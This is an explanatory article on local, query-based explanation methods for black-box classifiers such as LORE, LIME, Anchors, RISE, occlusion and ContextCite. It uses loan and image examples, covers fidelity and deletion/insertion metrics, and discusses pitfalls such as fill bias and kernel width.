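# Explaining a model's decision from generated neighbours: rules, exemplars and their known pitfalls

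## Explaining one decision by querying the model nearby

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a decision about it, such as whether to grant a loan application or whether a photographed mole is suspicious. A training procedure usually builds modern classifiers from past examples, and the result may be too large or complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers call a model a black box when a person can submit inputs and read the outputs but doesn't know or can't understand its inner workings. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) extends the term beyond neural networks to systems pieced together from old software and hand-coded expert rules.

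Anyone who can query such a model can still learn something about why it made a decision by repeatedly changing the input a little and checking whether the decision changes. Many explanation methods automate this process and summarize the results in a short statement. They explain the decision b(x) that the black box b makes for a single input, called the instance and usually written x.

People want different things from an explanation. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a customer whose credit application a model has turned down with a regulator examining the same model. The customer may want to know how their case differs from those of similar customers who got the credit, while the regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. In a complete account of the model, the customer's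 answer would be hard to find among rules about other people. Credit applicants also have practical reasons to ask for an explanation. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart at different US credit bureaus. It also cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, which it interprets as giving people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

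Developers also care about single decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject, which was a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

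The earliest methods for explaining models from their answers explained whole models. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that queries a neural network and fits a decision tree, a branching series of tests, to the answers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied occlusion to image classifiers. In 2016, Ribeiro's team introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations ("model-agnostic" means that the method works on any type of model). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). Two methods that return rules followed in 2018. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented Anchors in the paper *Anchors*, and Guidotti's group presented LORE, short for Local Rule-Based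 Explanations. ABELE, described in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), extended LORE to images in 2019.

### The locality assumption

If a model decides loans from age and income alone, every possible applicant is a point on a chart with those two axes. The decision boundary is the line on that chart where the model's decision changes from refusal to approval. With dozens of fields, the boundary becomes a surface in too many dimensions to draw. The boundary as a whole may curve in complicated ways, but the hope is that a short stretch of it close to one applicant is nearly straight and so can be described briefly.

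Pedreschi and colleagues list this as a hypothesis, claiming only "a high chance" that the boundary near each data point is clear and simple. They argue that if the boundary were complicated around every training point, the model would probably be overfitting, that is, following accidents of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. That would contradict their starting assumption that the model is good. The argument is reasonable, but it does not guarantee a simple boundary near a particular applicant, because a model can perform well overall while its boundary is complicated in a few places. Someone who suspects that the model is bad also cannot rely on an argument that assumes it is good.

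The inventors of the methods have made similar concessions. When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the instance. Two years later, their paper *Anchors* acknowledged that a model's local behaviour "may be extremely non-linear".

Some measurements do favour querying the model nearby. To test LORE, Guidotti and colleagues compared one decision tree, fitted to a black box's answers on all the test cases, with a separate small tree for each case. On records of criminal defendants, the single tree had a depth of 12, while the local trees averaged 4.7. On a dataset that sorts 1,000 people into good and bad creditors, the single tree's agreement with the black box scored 0.571 out of 1 and the local trees' agreement scored 0.988. But these two scores describe different inputs, because each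 tree was scored on the inputs it had learned from. The single tree had learned from the test cases, and each local tree from neighbours generated around one person. On the person whose decision was being explained, the rates were much closer, at 0.925 for the local trees and 0.880 for the single one. The local tree therefore disagreed with the black box about that person's own case for seven or eight creditors in a hundred.

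Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call "local" a loose term and illustrate the problem with a toy experiment. They trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, drew circles of shrinking radius around one instance, and fitted a straight-line model to 2,000 points from inside each circle. The first feature's weight was positive in the widest circle but negative in the narrower ones. Agreement with the network rose as the circle shrank, and both the weights and the agreement had almost settled by the last two circles. The assumption that a straight-line model fits nearby therefore held here once the circle was small enough, but anyone who saw only the widest circle would have learned the wrong direction for the first feature. However, an explanation that is accurate in a tiny region applies to hardly any other input.

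### The procedure in five steps

Authors divide the common procedure differently. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, count three steps and Knab and colleagues count four, while *bLIMEy* (2019), a framework for building such explainers from separate parts, has three modules. The full procedure has five steps. The instance used here, from the LORE paper, is a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800, and we assume that the model refuses the loan.

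1. Represent the instance in parts that a person can recognise. The loan application already comes in fields. For a text, the parts can be its words, each present or absent; for a photograph, patches of similar pixels. ABELE uses a latent space instead, the short numerical code into which a generative model compresses inputs and from which it rebuilds them. The choice limits what the explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, no list of present and absent patches can explain why.

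2. Perturb the instance. A perturbation is a change to the instance that produces a new input for the model: the clerk's age goes from 22 to 27, say, or the income from 800 to 950. Hundreds or thousands of such inputs make up the neighbourhood. Some may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model trained or which it will meet in use.

3. Label the neighbours by submitting each one to the black box and recording its decision. These labels are the model's own answers, so whether a given applicant would in fact repay the loan plays no part. The step presumes free access. Guidotti and colleagues expect such access in a court case or when a company stress-tests its own product; a refused customer at home will rarely have it. Queries also take time. In 2016 a LIME explanation took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes for a large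 image network.

4. Fit or search for a summary. Most of the methods fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a small tree or a linear formula that reproduces the black box's answers on the neighbourhood, and some give nearer neighbours more weight. Others search through candidate rules and keep one that passes a test.

5. Read out the explanation from the summary, as weights, as a rule or as examples.

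The outline also covers methods that fit no surrogate. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) describes a broad class of methods, including occlusion, by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it explains and how it summarises each feature's influence.

Most of the problems arise in the second step. The neighbourhood determines where the surrogate imitates the black box, and therefore what the explanation describes. Poyiadzi and colleagues applied several methods to the same instance and network and got very different neighbourhoods. Laugel and colleagues found that a surrogate fitted for one instance can follow the overall shape of the decision boundary instead of the part near that instance. Drawing neighbours at random adds instability, meaning that the explanation varies across reruns, near-identical instances or settings of the method.

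### A map, a rule or a set of examples

The refused clerk could receive any of three kinds of answer.

A map of important parts scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the decision one way or the other. On a photograph, the scores appear as shading over the picture, which researchers call a saliency map. On a loan application, the scores form a list, where low income might weigh heavily towards refusal and age rather less. The list ranks the fields but does not show what income would have been enough.

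A factual rule is a conjunction of conditions that the instance satisfies, offered as the reason for its decision. In the LORE example, the rule is that a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900 is refused. A counterfactual rule is a conjunction of conditions under which the surrogate gives a different decision. For the same clerk, an income above 900 leads to approval. Because this rule comes from the surrogate tree, the bank's model may still refuse a clerk who acts on it and raises their income to 901.

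The third kind of answer consists of whole inputs. An exemplar is a generated input that resembles the instance and that the model puts in the same class. A counter-exemplar also resembles the instance, but the model puts it in a different class. For the clerk, an exemplar might be an invented clerk of 24 who earns 850 and is also refused the loan, and a counter-exemplar might be an invented clerk of 22 who earns 950 and gets it. The reader has to work out what separates the two. This is easy with three fields and harder with a picture, but the format has proved useful for pictures because a condition on a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) applies ABELE in this way, with synthetic pictures of lesions as the examples.

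Exemplars are easy to confuse with prototypes. A prototype is a typical member of a class, chosen from a dataset to represent it, and it stays the same whichever decision is being explained. An exemplar, as the term is used here, is generated to explain one decision and need not match any real case. Usage varies, and Guidotti and colleagues mention classifiers that generate their prototypes in a latent space. Those prototypes are part of how the classifier works, so the technique cannot explain a black box that is already trained.

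### Measuring agreement

Fidelity is how often the surrogate agrees with the black box on a stated set of inputs, whereas accuracy compares a model with the truth. Craven and Shavlik measured the two separately from the beginning. On heart-disease records, their tree agreed with the neural network on 94.1% of test cases and gave the correct diagnosis in 81.8%, against 84.5% for the network. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat all the network's mistakes, as it should. A fidelity figure is close to meaningless without the set of inputs it was measured on, as the two sets of trees in the LORE comparison illustrate.

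Rules have two further measures. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying a rule that get the stated decision, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. For a rule A and an input z drawn from some distribution D, precision is P(b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A) and coverage is P(z satisfies A). Suppose a program invents 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of them satisfy the clerk's rule, and the model refuses 190 of those 200. The rule then has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 20%. Adding conditions to a rule often raises its precision, but lowers its coverage or leaves it unchanged.

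Both numbers depend on D. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues define them over perturbed inputs, so the 95% figure would describe invented applicants, and the rule might do better or worse on the bank's actual applicants.

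## Occlusion: removing parts of the input

The simplest way to perturb an input is to take out one part of it and measure how far the model's output moves. Researchers call this occlusion when the input is a picture and usually leave-one-out when it is a text. A bare decision either flips or stays the same, so most versions use a graded output instead. Let f(x) be the probability that the black box gives to the class it chose for the instance x. The score of part i is then

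a_i = f(x) − f(x with part i removed).

If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a patch covers the dog's head, the head scores 0.6. A negative score means covering the part raised the probability, so the part counted against the class.

### One part at a time

A program covers one corner of a photograph with a small square, runs the model on the altered picture and records f. It then moves the square a few pixels and repeats until the square has covered every part of the picture. Colouring each position by its score gives the map. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square to test whether a network was recognising objects or only their surroundings. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the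 output depended most on a wheel, although the strongest feature in one of the network's late layers responded to lettering on the car.

Occluding squares can cut across object boundaries. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes blacking out superpixels instead, which are segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. Superpixels follow object outlines better than squares do, but the resulting map cannot be finer than the segmentation.

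The method needs one query for the original input and one for each altered version. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions across a 224-pixel picture and 21 down, so there are 441 altered pictures. Cutting the same picture into fifty segments would require only fifty altered pictures.

Patch size also affects the result. A tiny patch on a dog's ear leaves the dog easy to recognise, so every position may score close to zero, while a very large patch hides the dog along with half the background. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about a different way of making maps, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a tiger cat and chooses 35 pixels as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. This choice is based on how the map looks, so it doesn't establish which size best reflects the model.

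For text, the program deletes each word in turn or replaces it with a placeholder. Deleting "not" from the review "The food was not good" would probably reverse a classifier's decision, while deleting "The" would probably have no effect. A text of n words needs n altered versions. For long documents, researchers often remove whole sentences or passages instead, which takes fewer queries but shows less precisely which words matter, as a larger patch does in an image.

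### When either part is enough, and when both are needed

Removing parts one at a time can give misleading scores when the parts work together. Suppose two banks use models that look only at age and income. The first bank refuses anyone who is 25 or under or earns at most 900. The second refuses only people who are 25 or under and earn at most 900. Both banks refuse the clerk from the earlier example, who is 22 and earns 800. We remove a field by replacing its value with a typical applicant's, say an age of 40 or an income of 1,500. Let f be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

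| Fields kept from the clerk's application | First bank (either is enough) | Second bank (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Age and income | 1 | 1 |
| Income only | 1 | 0 |
| Age only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

At the first bank, removing either age or income changes nothing because the other still leads to a refusal, so both fields score 1 − 1 = 0. The clerk would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the whole decision. At the second bank, removing either field turns the refusal into an approval, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores add up to 2, although removing both fields lowers f by only 1, because each field gets full credit for their joint effect.

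Removing pairs of parts would expose the first bank's rule, but 100 parts form 4,950 pairs. A picture may also contain the same evidence three or four times, so removing two parts would still leave some of it. Nobody can try every subset, because 100 parts have 2 to the power of 100 of them.

### Removing random subsets

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, sample the subsets at random. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, lays a 7-by-7 grid over the picture and keeps or removes each cell with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount. Choosing each pixel separately would create far more possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output for no useful reason. The program multiplies the picture by the mask, which darkens the removed areas to black, and queries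 the model. After thousands of masks, the score of pixel i is

S_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1],

where M is the random mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E is the average. As Covert and Lundberg put it, this is the mean prediction when the pixel is included, if one ignores the soft edges. In one of the RISE examples, a network found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of a flock. The map for "cow" lit up on the one black sheep.

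Suppose both banks also record a third field that neither model uses, such as a phone number, and RISE keeps each field with probability 1/2. At the first bank, every subset that contains the clerk's age or income leads to a refusal, so both fields score 1. The phone number scores 3/4, because three of the four ways to keep or remove age and income still lead to a refusal. At the second bank, age and income score 1/2 each and the phone number scores 1/4. RISE therefore picks out both relevant fields at both banks, including the one where single removals found nothing. However, the relevant fields score exactly 1/4 more than the phone number at each bank, so the clerk cannot learn from a map that shows only the contrast between fields whether changing one of them would be enough.

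When parts contribute independently, the extra sampling in RISE has no benefit. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a linear model, f(x) = x·w + b, where w holds one weight per part. If removed parts are set to zero, the occlusion score of part i is x_i w_i. The RISE score is half of that plus a constant shared by all parts, so the two methods rank the parts identically.

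Random masking requires many queries. For the standard image networks VGG16 and ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 and 8,000 masks, about nine and eighteen times the 441 queries of the sliding square. Even then, some maps showed specks of importance in the background because the sample was finite, especially where objects differed in size. LIME also removes random subsets, but fits a linear formula to the model's outputs instead of averaging them.

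### What fills the gap

An occlusion score always compares a part of the input with a particular substitute. Every pixel in an image must hold some value, so "removing" a region means replacing it with something else, such as black, grey, a blur, noise or new content from an image generator. The model then responds to the replacement as well as to what remains. In the loan example, we replaced the clerk's age with that of a typical applicant, 40. If the typical age had been 24, the second bank would still have refused the clerk, and age would have scored 0 instead of 1.

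In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs and classified the altered images with a ResNet-50. The model labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. These labels reasonably describe a picture full of black squares. Across many photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. The label often changed even when the team removed the least relevant patches first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions had little to do with its subject.

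This also affected the explanations. The team ran LIME on the same network with eight different fill colours and compared the lists of most important patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The lists matched barely more than random lists would.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to use a vision transformer, which processes a picture as separate patches, so a program can drop some of them and leave nothing in their place. The transformer they tested mostly kept its original label, or switched to a related one, even after losing large parts of the picture. The second is to retrain the network on pictures with half the patches missing, so that gaps are no longer unlike its training data. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, similarly train a new classifier on masked and unmasked pictures together,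 filling the gaps with noise that has the same average and spread as the picture. But someone with only query access can neither drop patches inside the model nor retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model from the one whose decision needed explaining.

Choosing a better fill is hard. According to Picard and colleagues, a good fill should remove information while keeping the picture close to the model's training data. They tested eleven fills, including zero, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels, and found that the more thoroughly a fill removed information, the less the picture resembled that data. Several fills were not neutral either, since a ResNet50 assigned a class with high confidence to pictures containing only the fill.

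A generated fill looks more natural but can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues describe a model that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. If an explanation correctly marks the snow as important, the program removes it, and the generator, guided by the rest of the picture, paints in more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the snow appears not to matter. If the program removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that space with snow too, adding to the evidence the model uses. They propose to fill the removed area with an image computed for each network to drive the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. This fill struck a better balance than the others, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

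### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for comparing how well different maps reflect the model. To compute the deletion score, a program removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the original class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good, because removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. For the insertion score, the program starts from an emptied picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

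On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.142 for the sliding square and 0.122 for LIME. Its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.662 for the sliding square and 0.694 for LIME. RISE used 8,000 queries per picture and LIME used 1,000, so the comparison between them partly reflects the difference in queries.

Every point on either curve is the model's output for a partly filled picture, so the fill can distort the test just as it distorts the map. The RISE paper notes that if the first region restored to a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may label it "balloon". Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often predict what lies under a small blur. RISE also makes its maps by darkening pixels to zero, so a map scores well on its deletion test if it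 predicts the effect of the same fill used to make it.

Setting parts of an input to zero and adding noise to them can give opposite importance rankings, even for the same two-part linear model. Suppose the first part has value 10 and weight 1, and the second has value 1 and weight 5. Setting a part to zero changes the output by its value times its weight, which is 10 for the first part and 5 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output on average by half the weight, which is 0.5 for the first part and 2.5 for the second.

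Picard and colleagues found the same thing on real networks. They scored more than fifteen kinds of map on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill. The insertion ranking for ResNet50 was steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the network's training data. If the ranking mainly reflects how the network handles such pictures, its steadiness is weak evidence that it is reliable.

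A medical study shows how much a fill can hide. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They then computed deletion scores for several kinds of map on 116 test scans, removing patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer, much as Jain's team dropped patches. The table gives some of the scores; lower is better. Grad-CAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and HiResCAM build maps from the network's internal signals.

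| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map barely beat a random order and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. The order of the first two maps differs between columns, but this means little because their margins of error overlap. More importantly, a hospital testing with black patches might have dismissed all the maps as useless. The study covers a single model with a test accuracy of only 57%, and the gaps may differ for a more accurate one.

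These scores are still the usual measure. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. They evaluate the maps with the same fills as the RISE paper, zero for deletion and a blur for insertion. Optimising maps for a score also optimises them for any effect of the fill that raises the score.

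### Removing passages from a language model's context

Language models often answer questions from documents placed in their input, known as the context, and a user may want to know which sentences an answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences, without a placeholder, and records the probability that the model would have generated its original answer from what is left. A sparse linear formula fitted to these probabilities then gives each sentence a score, with most scores at zero. Because an answer usually depends on few sentences, fitting a sparse formula takes fewer queries. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

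The team tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. The main measure, a form of deletion score, was the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the one, three or five top-ranked sentences. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on the model's attention, its gradients or sentence similarity. In a separate test, the team planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

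Leave-one-out may come to require fewer model evaluations. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that if the model responds smoothly enough to partial removal, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the text. Their algorithm uses the model's gradients, though, so someone with only query access can't run it. It also estimates the same single-removal effects, so a fact stated twice may still score zero in both places.

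Repetition of this kind is common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents, such as financial reports that repeat a chart's figures in the text. In a test sample from one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a second copy of a needed fact outside the place that the benchmark marked as the source. The team selected questions with copies that a model had answered correctly. They hid the marked place first, then every copy they had found. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of the answers stayed correct after the first step and 53% after the second. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct without the marked place but failed once all the known copies were hidden. Each figure rests on only 25 to 32 questions, but the pattern matches that of the first bank. ContextCite's random removals split the credit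 among the copies here, which is better than scoring each copy at zero. Hiding every copy shows that an answer depends on the fact, but no combination of removals can show which copy the model used.

The second copy may also lie outside the context, because a language model learns many facts in training. If it has already learned what a passage says, removing the passage changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model could have answered without it. Scores based on further removals can't separate the two cases, because they fail in the same way.

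To tell whether a model had used the retrieved passages or answered from memory, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact instead of removing it. They changed a value, typically a date, to a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that kept the true value had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. They then tested how well removal scores could identify the answers from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 removals per answer, scored 0.51, although only 35 of that model's answers came from memory.

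Replacing a value works better here than removing it, because replacement forces a choice between two values, while after removal the model can still supply the old value from another source. But a model may also react to the false date itself. About a quarter of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, contained both the planted value and the true one, along with an objection that the source looked wrong.

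## Random sampling and distance weighting

Like RISE, LIME removes random subsets of an input's parts, but it weights the altered inputs by their closeness to the original before fitting a linear model. The region this linear model describes depends on where LIME draws its samples and how steeply their weights fall with distance.

### The LIME algorithm

LIME represents the instance x as a list x′ of ones, with one entry for each distinct word of a text or each superpixel of a photograph. A sample z′ is a copy of this list with some of the ones changed to zeros. LIME turns z′ back into a real input z by removing the words or greying out the superpixels whose entries are zero. It then runs the black box on z to get f(z), the probability of the class being explained.

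Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of parts to keep and then choose which ones, so some samples lose a single word and others lose nearly all their words. In the image version, as Tan, Tian and Li (2023) describe it in *GLIME*, each superpixel is instead kept or greyed out with equal probability, so about half of the picture is grey in a typical sample. With 50 superpixels, only about one sample in 80,000 would have ten or fewer greyed out.

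Tables need a different procedure because a numerical field such as age can't be absent. This procedure is in the library's code but not in the 2016 paper. By default, the module for tables, *lime tabular*, divides each numerical feature into four brackets that each hold a quarter of the training values. For every sample, it picks a bracket at random for each feature and draws a value from inside it. The feature's entry in z′ is 1 if that value is in the same bracket as the instance's own value, and 0 otherwise. If the user turns the brackets off, each value is the feature's training average plus random noise with the same standard deviation as the training data.

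Either way, the samples do not cluster around x. Suppose the applicants at the clerk's bank earn 1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and the bank refuses a clerk who earns 800. To explain the refusal, the program without brackets would draw incomes centred on 1,500, and only about 8% of them would be lower than the clerk's. The LIME documentation lists an option to centre the samples on x, but it is off by default. Even with the option on, the code spreads the samples as widely as the training data. It also draws each feature separately, which can produce combinations that no real applicant has.

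Closeness comes in only afterwards, through the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the sample and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. LIME then looks for the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w_0 − w·z′)² + Ω(w),

so an error on a near sample costs more than an equal error on a distant one. The last term, Ω, is a regulariser, meaning a penalty on complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K parts in the formula. They select them with the lasso, a regression technique that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the chosen K by weighted least squares. The library uses ridge regression by default, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients and so pulls them all towards zero.

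The coefficients are the explanation. If the clerk's bracket is "income at most 900" and its coefficient is 0.3, the formula gives a refusal probability 0.3 higher inside the bracket than outside it.

### How much the weights favour near samples

For tables, the library sets the kernel width to 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. A calculation shows how little this width does when there are many features. Suppose the features are independent and have no brackets, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the instance sits at the mean. The squared distance D² of a sample is then a sum of d squared random values that average 1 each. It averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), which becomes small relative to d as d grows. Since σ² is 0.5625d, a typical sample has a weight of

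exp(−d/(0.5625d)) = exp(−1.78) ≈ 0.17.

The d cancels out, so this figure is the same for ten features as for a thousand. Multiplying every weight by 0.17 would not change which formula fits best, apart from the effect of the penalty. Only differences between the weights can make the fit local, and these shrink as features are added.

| Number of features | Weights one standard deviation either side of the average D² | Spread of each feature after weighting (1 = no narrowing) |
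|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.998 |

The last column comes from multiplying each feature's bell curve, exp(−t²/2), by the kernel's factor for that feature, exp(−t²/σ²). The product is a slightly narrower bell curve with variance σ²/(σ² + 2). With 100 features, weighting is about the same as drawing unweighted samples with 98% of the original spread, so the fit is almost global. The program is also unlikely to draw near samples by chance, because fewer than one in 100,000 has half the usual squared distance or less, and the library draws 5,000 by default.

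The kernel in *lime tabular* is flatter than the one in the paper because the code takes the square root of the paper's formula, which raises the typical weight from 0.17 to 0.41. With the default brackets, D² is the number of features whose bracket has changed. It can't exceed d, so no sample has a weight below 0.41. An invented applicant who falls in a different bracket from the clerk on every field still counts two-fifths as much as one who matches on every field.

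### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested LIME on a model whose correct explanation is obvious, a linear formula f(x) = a_1 x_1 + … + a_d x_d + b. Each a_j is the slope of feature j, the amount by which the output rises when x_j rises by 1. They derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. Their version has brackets but no penalty, measures the true distance between sample and instance, and has 2σ² in the kernel where the 2016 paper has σ². Their result amounts to

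coefficient of feature j = a_j × (average of x_j inside the instance's bracket − average of x_j outside it),

with both averages weighted by the kernel.

Under the formula, a feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero because its slope is zero. In one experiment, the model was 10x_1 − 10x_2, and eight other features were unused. At a width of 1, LIME gave x_1 and x_2 coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other features coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. The features and signs were correct, but the two coefficients had very different sizes even though the slopes were equally steep.

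However, the difference in brackets depends on the kernel width, and at some widths it is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53 in the same experiment, x_2 disappeared from the explanation. The same effect can occur for a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 1, when the instance has the value 0.6, in the bracket from 0 to 0.67. With a very wide kernel, the average is 0.32 inside the bracket and −0.11 outside it, so the coefficient is 0.43. A narrower kernel shifts the weight towards 0.6, close to the bracket's upper edge, and samples just above that edge raise the outside average. At a width of 0.88 the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. At 0.5 it is −0.25, even though the model's output rises with this feature everywhere.

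*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the library's default weights, which depend only on how many brackets have changed. For a linear model, the width cancels out of the formula, so changing it can't make a feature's coefficient vanish. For other models, coefficients can still vanish at certain widths. The slope also can't be read from the size of a coefficient. With a slope of 1 and normally distributed data, the coefficient is about 0.43 for an instance in the third quarter of the values and 1.7 for one in the top quarter. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts when the black box was a decision tree.

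With a very wide kernel, the coefficient compares the model's average output inside the bracket with its average over all samples. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a similar interpretation for photographs, where a superpixel has a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher when that superpixel is present. This comparison can be useful, but it describes the model's behaviour across all the samples, most of which may be far from the instance.

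### Credit for features the model does not use

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so it can't show whether an explanation is local. Laugel and colleagues instead used LIME to explain a random forest trained on two interlocking crescents of points. They explained its decisions for three points near differently angled stretches of the decision boundary, but LIME's lines had similar slopes for all three. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to sampling over the whole dataset, which favours features that matter in most places over features that matter only near the instance. In a decision tree, for example, a test near the root affects most inputs, while a test near a leaf affects only the few that reach it. The crowding of distances in high dimensions can't explain the similar slopes, because the data have only two features.

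They then scored each surrogate's fidelity on new points in a small ball around the instance. Narrowing LIME's kernel raised the score from 0.89 to 0.96 on the crescents but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit data, and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.83 on a tennis dataset. Their own method searches for the nearest point that the model puts in the other class, then draws samples evenly from a ball around it. It scored 0.97 on the crescents, 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. Moving the centre of the samples therefore improved fidelity more than reweighting samples drawn from everywhere.

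A model with a switch makes the problem easier to see. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model

f(X) = X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0, and X3 + X4 if X6 > 0.

For an instance with X1 = X2 = 0.2, X3 = X4 = 0.9 and X6 = −0.3, the model adds X1 and X2 and returns 0.4. It doesn't use X3 or X4 here, so small changes to them would have no effect.

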